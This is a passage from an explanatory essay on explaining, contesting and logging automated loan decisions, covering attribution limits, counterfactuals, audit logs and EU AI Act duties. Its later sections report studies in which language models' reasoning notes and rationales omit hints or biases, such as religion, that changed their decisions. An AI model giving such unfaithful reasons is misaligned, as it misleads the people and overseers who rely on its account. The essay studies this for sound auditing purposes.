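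Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. This is a fair criticism of ranked lists of factors. But the statement that the courier's score would have been 0.18 without the debt is true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The bank could still be selective, mentioning her card balance and leaving out the debt. The specification limits this by requiring the bank's letter to include every input whose correction alone would have reversed the decision.

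### What a share cannot tell an applicant

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a feature attribution to infer how changing a feature would affect the prediction can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference when they read an attribution as advice. For example, if the card balance added 0.10 to the risk, they may conclude that a lower balance would reduce it.

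The result covers methods with two properties. A method is "complete" if its shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score of a reference group. It is "linear" if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, an input's share depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

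Suppose a model predicts risk from the card balance alone, the average score is 0.13 and the applicant scores 0.23. Completeness requires the balance's share to be 0.10, the difference between the two scores, however risk varies with the balance. The same share can therefore come from models in which paying off part of the balance has opposite effects. If risk rises steadily with the balance, paying some of it off would help, but if risk peaks just below the applicant's balance and then declines, paying off a little would make the score worse.

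Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs, as long as the model is flexible enough, which most neural networks are. For any share and any behaviour close to the applicant, some model has both. They express the consequence in terms of a test that uses only the share to decide between two possibilities, such as "raising this input raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score":

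specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the test's guaranteed rate of being right when one possibility holds, and specificity is its guaranteed rate when the other does. Tossing a coin instead of using the model would score 0.5 on both, and no test based on the share can guarantee a better combination.

This is a worst-case result, and real models might be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing when used to predict which way to change an input or whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data.

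The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. A SHAP chart of the invented three-input score would therefore reliably show which way each input should move, but the same chart for the supplier's network might not. The network's SHAP values would still meet their definition, and the mistake would be to use them to decide which way to move an input.

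*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It recommends giving one share to the group as a whole. For example, a lender could report a single share for "unpaid debts" instead of dividing it among the number of debts, their total and the age of the oldest.

To find out what would happen if an input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and rerunning the model, many times if necessary. The courier's bank can easily do this. Trying ten realistic values for each of the 30 inputs takes 300 runs, and trying every combination of those values for every pair of inputs takes another 43,500. A network with 13,301 adjustable numbers could finish all 43,800 runs in seconds.

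### Good scores for bad reasons

Researchers often score faithfulness automatically by hiding parts of the input and seeing how the output changes. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, compared such scores with a lawyer's opinion. They trained a language model to predict from European Court of Human Rights documents whether the court had found a violation. Two methods, MaRC and ISR, then extracted the passages that seemed to drive each prediction.

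Two of the scores work as follows:

- **Sufficiency** is high if the model stays about as confident when it reads only the extracted passages. If its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.85, sufficiency is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.
- **Comprehensiveness** is high if the model loses confidence when it reads everything except those passages. If its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60.

The researchers then adjusted both scores by comparing them with the model's behaviour on a blank text. MaRC scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen words. ISR scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness, but its 0.28 for sufficiency was barely better than random. In a further test, which removes the supposedly important words and retrains the model, ISR ranked above MaRC, but neither came first. A supplier could therefore make its explanation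 method look better than it is by reporting only its best faithfulness score.

A lawyer read the passages extracted from ten cases and judged whether they supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to establish it. The passages extracted by ISR failed on both counts in nine cases, and those extracted by MaRC failed on both in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or stray dates and section numbers. Another lawyer, who picked out passages by hand, chose whole paragraphs that formed a coherent account.

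Only one expert judged the passages, on only ten cases, so the exact proportions mean little. The methods may also have misrepresented what the model relied on, or the model may really have relied on scraps of text that no lawyer would accept. If it did, the explanation was useful because it exposed a bad model. An expert's dislike of an explanation doesn't show which is true, so faithfulness needs a separate test, though that test can't show whether the reasons are acceptable.

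Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to judge the passages in place of the lawyer. The best model reached only fair agreement with the lawyer, and the sample was too small to measure agreement reliably. All three were older open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest current systems could do.

### Whether people do better with an explanation

An explanation that people like may still not help them. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists did not understand interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. A readable scorecard may therefore not make loan officers more vigilant, because an officer who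 can follow every step may be less inclined to ask whether the inputs are right.

A test of whether explanations are useful should measure what people do, not how satisfied or confident they feel. A bank could plant errors in some files, then give one group of officers only the score and another group the score with reasons. If officers with only the score caught 12 of 20 errors and those who also saw reasons caught 9, the reasons would seem to encourage over-reliance, even if every officer preferred having them. With so few errors, the gap could easily be due to chance, so the bank would need a larger trial before acting on it.

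The bank also has to include files without errors. Otherwise, an explanation that made officers suspicious of everything would get a perfect score.

### Recourse assumes the decision was right

Even a faithful explanation that people understand may not help them overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that research on explanations has concentrated on recourse and neglected contestability, because contestability lacked a clear formal definition. Recourse treats a loan refusal as correct, while an applicant contesting it believes the lender was wrong and needs evidence of the error.

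They define a wrong decision by comparing what the lender did with what it was trying to do. A perfect lender would approve exactly the people who would repay, which nobody can know in advance. A lender with perfect statistics would know the true probability of default for people with the courier's correct data, and would refuse her if it was above 0.20. The real bank relies on the network's estimate and whatever its files contain. Comparing these decisions gives four levels of error, ranked by how strong the grounds for reversal are.

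| Level | What has gone wrong | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged what would really happen: the applicant would have repaid | Relevant evidence the model never received |
| Epistemic contestability | The lender misjudged what the applicant's correct data justify | Wrong inputs; disagreement between equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about some similar applicant | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a sound intuition |
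| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar applicant, perhaps without affecting any decision | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

The standard explanation methods reach only the bottom two rows, even if the applicant's intuition is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on German Credit that rejected a person's request for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Such similar requests should surely get the same answer, so at least one decision is wrong. But the wrong one could be the hypothetical approval, in which case the actual refusal should stand.

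LIME gives even weaker grounds for disputing a decision. Suppose that, in a group of similar applicants, the true probability of repayment rises with income from 0.5 to 0.7, but the model's estimates fall from 1.0 to 0.6. LIME would correctly report that the model counts higher income against these applicants, and any of them could correctly object that this makes no sense. But if the lender approves everyone whose estimated probability is at least 0.5, it approves the whole group, and this is the right decision because their true probabilities also meet that threshold.

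Anchors can reveal a conflict between rules. In another German Credit example, the model refused every applicant in the training data who had a low checking-account status and wanted a loan lasting longer than about 31 months. Someone might reasonably think that good savings should be enough for a loan that long. Ten people in the training data fell under both rules, so if the savings rule is right, the model is wrong about someone like them. That doesn't establish that it was wrong about the person complaining.

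### Evidence that justifies a reversal

The courier's strongest argument against the decision is that the inputs were wrong, because the bank's own rule would approve her corrected file. This argument assumes that the model's result for the corrected file is right, but the bank can hardly dispute that result without casting doubt on its other decisions.

Evidence that the model never received, such as a delivery contract, is harder to use. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender with ideal statistics would not make more mistakes on average by considering additional evidence. Real lenders have no such statistics for a contract the model cannot read. The applicant therefore has to persuade an officer that the contract lowers the risk enough, and the outcome may depend on how well she negotiates.

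Disagreement between models is useful when the file is correct but the case is close. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 equally good networks would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse. If the correct decision is to approve, 70 networks are wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about this applicant, so

P(wrong) ≥ min[P(approve), P(refuse)] ≈ min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

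This bound of 30 per cent holds only if the applicant's data are correct, the lender's own network is a random draw from the equally good ones, and the supplier chooses the 100 networks at random. Even then, a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

The 30 per cent figure describes the process of picking a network, not this particular refusal. If refusal was correct, the bank made the right decision, and the 30 mistaken networks were ones it didn't use. The figure is therefore a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically. Freiesleben and colleagues, however, list it among the grounds for reversal.

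A low figure can also accompany a wrong decision. If all 100 networks had received the courier's false debt, all 100 might have refused her, and the bound would then be zero even though the refusal was wrong. The bank should therefore have applicants check their data before it reports any figure for disagreement.

### A lower bar for reopening a case

Counterfactuals look more useful if the aim is only to get a case reopened. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as having information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review, rather than evidence that is enough to overturn the decision.

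This removes much of the apparent conflict with Freiesleben and colleagues. If the lender refused an applicant but would have approved a loan of 1,382, the refusal is strange enough to deserve a review, even though it does not prove that the lender was wrong about the applicant.

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are most powerful for contesting discrimination, a subject that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If a candidate learns that an employer would have interviewed her had she been white, with everything else unchanged, she has strong grounds for a challenge, even if an extra year of experience would also have got her the interview.

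A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve both recourse and checking for discrimination, because explanations meant for recourse concentrate on things people can change, and people mostly cannot change their race, sex or age. Combinations of characteristics also matter, since being a white man might have helped a candidate even if being white or being a man alone would not have. Testing one alternative for each of three characteristics, alone and in combination, takes seven counterfactuals, while ten characteristics take 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could easily leave out the one that matters.

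Some challenges also depend on knowledge that few people have. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan, presumably since vegan diets are often low in iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so that reasoning does not apply to him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why it is wrong in his case.

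They agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for finding errors in the data. In their example, a lender has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant. She might happen to receive the counterfactual that exposes the mistake, but it would be easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

Both papers recommend letting people ask the model their own questions. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because unlimited queries could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. They would also provide a case worker to help people decide what to ask. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, and that well-off applicants might be better able to use what they learned to game the model. They have not tested the scheme with real applicants.

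They also assume that the decision is fully automated. In the courier's case, a loan officer confirmed the refusal, so the courier would also need to know what the officer considered. The bank could make good use of the officer's involvement by giving officers the case worker's role. An officer who can rerun the model while talking to an applicant could test several of her suggestions in one call, without giving her direct access to the model.

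### A test plan for the loan letter

The bank's specification already includes planting false debts, rerunning old refusals from the log, and asking readers to find an error. The evidence on explanations suggests making those tests stricter and adding others.

| Question | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the letter stable? | Generate the letter twice from the same file and the same model | The deciding factors change |
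| Is it faithful? | For 200 past refusals, change each factor the letter names and rerun the model | The score stays above the cut-off |
| Is it complete? | For the same refusals, have an outsider try realistic values for the other inputs, alone and in pairs | An input the letter leaves out would have reversed the decision |
| Could the model be hiding something? | Change only the sex or age in real applicants' files and rerun them | Decisions change, although the letters never mention sex or age |
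| Do applicants understand it? | Give readers either the old letter or the new one at random, with errors in half the files | Readers of the new letter catch no more errors, or raise more false alarms |
| Do officers rely on it too much? | Plant errors in files that officers see with or without reasons | Officers who see reasons approve more wrong recommendations |
| Can people contest a decision? | Send in receipts and contracts on behalf of test applicants | Nobody reviews the case, or the refusal stands after the corrected score falls below the cut-off |
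| Was it a close call? | Have the supplier train 100 equally good networks and run refused applicants through them | Applicants whom many of the networks would approve get no human review |

The bank should fix any failure in the first four tests before it recruits readers, because a clear letter that misdescribes the model will mislead people more effectively than an unclear one.

The reader test also needs enough people. If half the readers of the old letter find the error and the bank hopes the new letter will raise that to 65 per cent, the test needs about 170 readers per letter to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. A pilot with ten colleagues could catch confusing wording, but it could not show that the new letter works better.

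## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

The bank can run most of those tests only if it still has the courier's file, the version of the model that scored it, and the cut-off that applied that day. These records make the decision traceable, so an investigator can link the refusal to one stale entry even if the network itself is not explainable.

Traceability also covers more than a system's outputs. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) defines it as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. By this standard, a perfect log of the courier's refusal would not be enough without a record of the credit committee's reasons for choosing 0.20.

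### Reviewing the process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows its approach from English administrative law, under which courts review decisions by public bodies. Judges ask whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, avoided any appearance of bias, and did not simply hand the decision to somebody else. They mostly don't ask whether the decision was right, and the law imposes no general duty to give reasons.

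A reviewer could ask the same questions about the courier's refusal without looking inside the model. The bank relied on a false fact, its form had no field for relevant evidence, and the officer may have left the decision to the software. Cobbe and colleagues want private lenders to keep records that would make this kind of review possible, a property they call reviewability, but they don't want to impose public-law standards on those lenders. Their framework has four stages, which the bank could apply as follows.

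| Stage | Steps | What the bank would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Why it wanted a model; the risk assessment; the contract; the minutes approving the model and the cut-off |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | From the supplier: the dataset version, any records it excluded, the training settings, the test results, and who approved the release |
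| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Each applicant's inputs, the model version, the score, the officer's actions and the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Complaints, corrections, audit findings, and what the bank told whom |

Organisations often fail to record the human choices in this table because the people involved don't realise that anyone will need the information. Cobbe and colleagues call this "unwitting opacity". For example, the only explanation of the 0.20 cut-off might have been in an email that the bank deleted when an employee left.

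They also warn against recording everything, because doing so can bury useful information and create new privacy risks. Records should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. An incomplete record can also misdirect blame. If the bank logs the officer's click but not what was on the screen, the officer will look careless.

The framework leaves the bank to decide what is relevant, although the bank is the party under review. A bank that expected criticism of its human oversight could decide that nobody needs to know how long officers spend on each case. Regulators or contracts therefore need to set minimum contents for the records.

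### A record of one refusal

A log of the courier's application might contain these entries.

| Time | Entry | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:41:58 | Application received on version 12 of the form | What could she tell the bank? |
| 10:42:03 | Credit file received and copied, with a €900 unpaid debt and the name of the lender that reported it | Where did the wrong entry come from? |
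| 10:42:04 | Model 4.2 run on 30 stored inputs; score 0.23 | Did the model work as it normally does? |
| 10:42:04 | Cut-off of 0.20 applied, under a committee decision of 14 January; refusal recommended | Which rule applied, and who chose it? |
| 10:55:10 | Officer 118 opened the case; copy of the screen saved | What did the officer know? |
| 10:55:21 | Officer 118 confirmed the refusal without requesting documents | Did a person really review it? |
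| 10:56:00 | Letter sent; copy saved | What did the bank tell her? |
| 9 April, 14:20:00 | Receipt accepted; debt corrected; model 4.2 rerun; score 0.18 | Would correct data have changed the result? |
| 9 April, 15:05:00 | Officer 131 approved the loan and notified the credit bureau | Did anyone put it right? |

The officer spent eleven seconds on the case. One quick confirmation proves little, but if officers had confirmed 990 of 1,000 recommended refusals this quickly, the log would support the courier's argument under the GDPR that the score was the real decision.

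The bank keeps the March entries when it adds the April ones. If it had overwritten the debt figure, the log would contain a score of 0.23 beside inputs that produce 0.18, and an investigator might wrongly suspect a fault in the model.

An investigator can't tell from the log why the original lender never reported her repayment, or whether 0.20 was a sensible cut-off. "Model 4.2" is also only a label unless it is linked to other records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends combining a log of individual results with unique identifiers for datasets and for each training run. An investigator who noticed that the model scored self-employed people badly could follow the version number back to the training data and check whether it included any.

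### Triggers, retention and tampering

The bank should log every event that affects a result or changes the rules, such as overriding a score or installing a new model. It should log approvals as well as refusals, because a regulator looking for discrimination has to compare the two. Storage would cost little, since 100,000 applications at five kilobytes each would take up half a gigabyte.

The bank also has to keep every old version of the model for as long as it may need to rerun a case. The supplier's network takes up only about 53 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so the contract is more likely to be an obstacle than disk space is.

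After a complaint, the bank may be tempted to improve its records. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. The bank calculates a hash for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the bank later alters entry 500 to show that the officer spent four minutes on the case. This changes the hash of entry 500 and of every entry after it. The bank could recalculate all these hashes to hide the change, so someone outside the bank needs a copy of the latest one. If the bank sends that hash to an auditor every night, the altered chain will no longer match the auditor's copy.

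*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several variations, including blockchains and Merkle trees, for different assumptions about whom to trust. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. With such a tree, the bank could prove that the courier's entry is in a log of a million by disclosing about 20 hashes, without showing anyone else's data.

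Neither method ensures that an entry is true, so a hash chain would preserve the false €900 debt. It also can't show that the bank failed to log an event, although a customer with a refusal letter that matches no entry could.

### Privacy and access

A detailed log is a tempting target for thieves because it contains every applicant's income and debts. Someone could also use its thousands of inputs and matching scores to train a copy of the supplier's model. The bank should therefore limit what each party can see. The courier needs her own entries, the supplier can investigate most faults without names, and an ombudsman needs the full record of the disputed case. The bank should also record who reads the log. Timing officers' decisions is a form of staff surveillance, so the bank should tell officers in advance how it will use the timings.

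The GDPR requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, which conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. One solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store and record in the log only a hash computed from the data and a long random value. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and the random value, and the log still passes its integrity checks. If the hash were computed from the data alone, someone could work out a deleted debt by hashing every plausible amount until one matched.

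### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes do not include answering an applicant's complaint, so a supplier might argue that logging error rates and unusual inputs is enough, even if nobody could reconstruct a particular refusal from them.

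The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for other uses such as credit scoring. The biometric logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the equivalent rule for deployers. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period. A bank that deleted its logs after six months could not reconstruct a decision for someone who complained in the seventh, so it should base the period on how late a complaint or lawsuit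 could arrive.

The words "under their control" leave the evidence split between the supplier and the bank, and neither article requires a common case number that would let an investigator match the two logs.

Article 26 also covers human oversight. According to the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, many teams think an organisational chart proves that they have assigned oversight to competent people. Better evidence would name the reviewer, set out the reviewer's powers and the conditions for intervening, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. The courier's refusal fits this description, since the software worked as designed.

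Two standards should supply more detail. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, which organisations should use alongside a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The second is the draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft. Its European adoption, listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue as *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, has a planned publication date of 14 June 2027. That is less than six months before the logging duties start for credit scoring, so a bank that waits for the final text will have little time to build its logging system.

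### When a model writes its own reasons

The supplier's network produces only a number, but a language model can produce a decision with a paragraph of reasons. Many language models also write long working notes, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Saving these notes may not give a bank the log of reasons that IEEE 7001 requires at its fourth level for investigators, because the model generates them as it generates any other text, and they may leave out whatever decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls such notes faithful only if they identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors guided the decision.

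Researchers often test this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its notes acknowledge the hint's influence.

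The experiment took 41,832 runs, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the cases that Young analysed. The notes acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of hints claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

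These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young used another AI model to judge whether the notes showed that the answer depended on the hint. A more lenient procedure, which accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgement, raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. Young also found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39 per cent in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. Suppliers that advertise a single faithfulness figure should therefore have to disclose how they measured it.

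The notes are still more informative than the final answers. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the notes mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of cases the notes mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. Some of this gap may exist only because answers to multiple-choice questions are short. Even so, a bank that saved only the final answers would lose much of the evidence.

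### Unmentioned factors in loan decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models from 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic and checked whether the decision changed. They counted a characteristic as an unmentioned bias if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

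Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the changed decisions. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Five models favoured women by about two points, and three favoured people with better English by between two and five. If the bank used such a model, the courier's grammar might affect her chances, and she could receive a letter that mentioned only her finances.

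These effects are averages over artificial applications, and an edit meant to change one characteristic may have changed others. Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42 per cent of the candidate characteristics for this reason but acknowledge that some flawed pairs may remain. They also use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

Newer models can also omit from their rationales a detail that changed their decision. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a fictional AI system, and give a short rationale. Tafveez then took cases in which a model had skipped the inspection and changed one detail at a time. Replacing scattered background records with a named report that might exist reversed 48 to 80 per cent of the selected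 decisions, depending on the model. The models mentioned this change in only 20 to 68 per cent of their new rationales.

Rationales could also stress factors that made little difference to the decision. When the stated probability of a problem rose to 70 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in more than 90 per cent of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30 per cent of cases. Tafveez chose cases where a change might matter, so the figures show that these mismatches can happen but not how common they are.

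### Using stated reasons as evidence

Some researchers think hint experiments are too strict a test of chains of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks.

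These results may be compatible with the loan experiments. A model may need its notes to solve a hard mathematics problem, so they are likely to contain the important steps. It could probably decide on a loan from a few figures without any notes, so the notes it does write could more easily give reasons that merely sound appropriate.

The bank should therefore treat a model's stated reasons as leads, and test them by changing the factor they name and rerunning the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 runs, which is strong evidence that the names caused the error. A full investigation usually took 5 to 15 such experiments and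 cost about one or two dollars.

They also tested three tools that try to interpret a model's internal activity. None helped another AI system predict which edits would change the model's behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone. The bank can't yet use such a tool, instead of experiments, to find the model's actual reasons.

For such experiments, the bank has to save the exact prompt, every document the model read, and the model's version and settings. An investigator also needs to run each version of the prompt many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the supplier has withdrawn the model by the time the courier complains, the investigator has only the stated reasons and cannot check them.

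### Following an action through several agents

Language models increasingly work as agents that use software tools and pass tasks to one another. Suppose the bank's agent requests the courier's credit file, the credit bureau's agent summarises it, the supplier's service calculates a score, and the bank's agent drafts a refusal for an officer to approve. If the bureau's agent shortened "payment received, update pending" to "unpaid", each company's log might look normal. Somebody would find the mistake only by comparing the bureau's original entry with the summary the bank received.

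*Agent Flight Recorder* therefore argues that logs must preserve whole sequences of actions, because harm usually arises from the sequence. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes similar research on "decision provenance", which traces the data that goes into a decision and the effects that follow, across technical and organisational boundaries. In practice, each request could carry a case number, the identifier of the step that triggered it, and the name of the organisation it serves. If all three companies saved these, an investigator could reconstruct the chain of requests.

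*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for record-keeping among three groups. Developers should build agents that log their inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, including plans they rejected. Deployers should adapt the logging to their circumstances and protect it from tampering. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes tasks among agents, should keep the records consistent across companies.

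For the loan, that would probably be the bank, which would need contracts requiring the bureau and the supplier to keep matching records. The arrangement fails if agents from different companies deal with each other directly, because nobody then operates a common layer. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), rules for vehicle software already require end-to-end traceability, but agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks face no equivalent requirement. The paper predicts that the first such rule to cover several industries will probably follow an accident.

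Even a complete trail leaves some questions for the forum to decide. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that records can connect an action to the person or organisation it served without showing whether the action was justified. The log could prove that the bank's agent refused the courier because of one word in another agent's summary, but the ombudsman would still have to decide whether the bank should have checked the original entry.

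## Publishing documentation and having it checked

Most people will never see the bank's log, so a journalist, a future applicant or another lender thinking of buying the same model has to rely on what the bank and its supplier publish. Organisations usually write these documents about themselves, so readers also need a way to check whether they are true.

### Datasheets, cards and company reports

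*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, takes its idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet listing their characteristics and recommended uses. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, and suitable uses. It mainly helps engineers decide whether to train a model on the data. A datasheet for the supplier's repayment histories might have shown that few of the borrowers were self-employed.

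Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card states the model's intended use, its training data and how well it performs, so that a developer or buyer can decide whether it suits their purpose. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups, because an average can hide a bad result for a small group. Suppose the supplier tests its credit model on 9,500 employees and 500 self-employed people. The model predicts that 10 per cent of the employees will default, and 10 per cent do. It predicts 20 per cent for the self-employed, but only 12 per cent default. Overall, it predicts a default rate of 10.5 per cent and the actual rate is 10.1 per cent, so it looks very accurate. The bank would need the separate figures to see that the model is too harsh on people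 like the courier.

A system card covers a whole product, including the filters and monitoring around the model. The cards that AI companies publish with major releases often include more than a hundred pages of tests for dangerous capabilities and unwanted behaviour. Researchers and journalists can compare the companies' claims with what they observe themselves.

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD has invited these developers to answer a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and it publishes the answers. Its first analysis of them, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. Governments and large customers can use the answers to compare companies' stated practices, but the framework doesn't require an audit, so a company that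 describes its process at length may look better than one with a better process and a shorter answer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but it helps developers meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Signatories complete a standard form about the model's design, training data and energy use. Companies that build products on the model receive some of this information, while the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request the rest. Developers of the most capable models must also send the AI Office a report on severe risks. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the form but does not require them to.

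None of these documents is addressed to the courier. The company schemes cover much more general models than the one that scored her, and a datasheet or model card would go to the bank. Either document could still help her indirectly if the bank read it and warned its loan officers about the model's weaknesses.

### What model cards leave out

*What's Documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and were most likely to skip the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. As a result, a buyer could often learn how a model was trained but not where it failed.

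*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares model cards with what ethics guidelines ask for. It uses a random sample of 25 from 83 relevant research papers, plus the EU's ALTAI checklist. It also analyses three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards, and ten actual cards. The earlier studies had praised five of these cards, and the other five came from the most popular models on Hugging Face in early 2025. The paper derives 43 requirements from these sources and records which sources mention each one.

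| Source | Requirements covered, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| ALTAI | 34 |
| IBM's FactSheets template | 24 |
| Original model card template | 20 |
| Five praised cards, taken together | 13 |
| Five popular cards, taken together | 11 |

None of the ten cards covered explainability. Puhlfürß and colleagues had looked for how and for whom the model generates explanations, and how the developer tested their quality. Of the 26 guidelines, 21 include a request for the first. The original model card template has no prompt for either, so a developer could complete every section conscientiously and still leave explainability out. The cards also omitted how people could override the model or contest harmful behaviour. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, and the researchers suspect that some developers treat cards as marketing.

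Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. All ten cards linked to other documents, which might contain some of the missing information. The popular models included an image generator and a tool that converts text into numbers for search, and it is unclear what explaining a decision would mean for either. Missing information about explanations would matter more for a credit model. The supplier could fill that gap with two lines on the card, one naming the explanation methods it had tested and the other reporting how often changing the factor they identified reversed the result.

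### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

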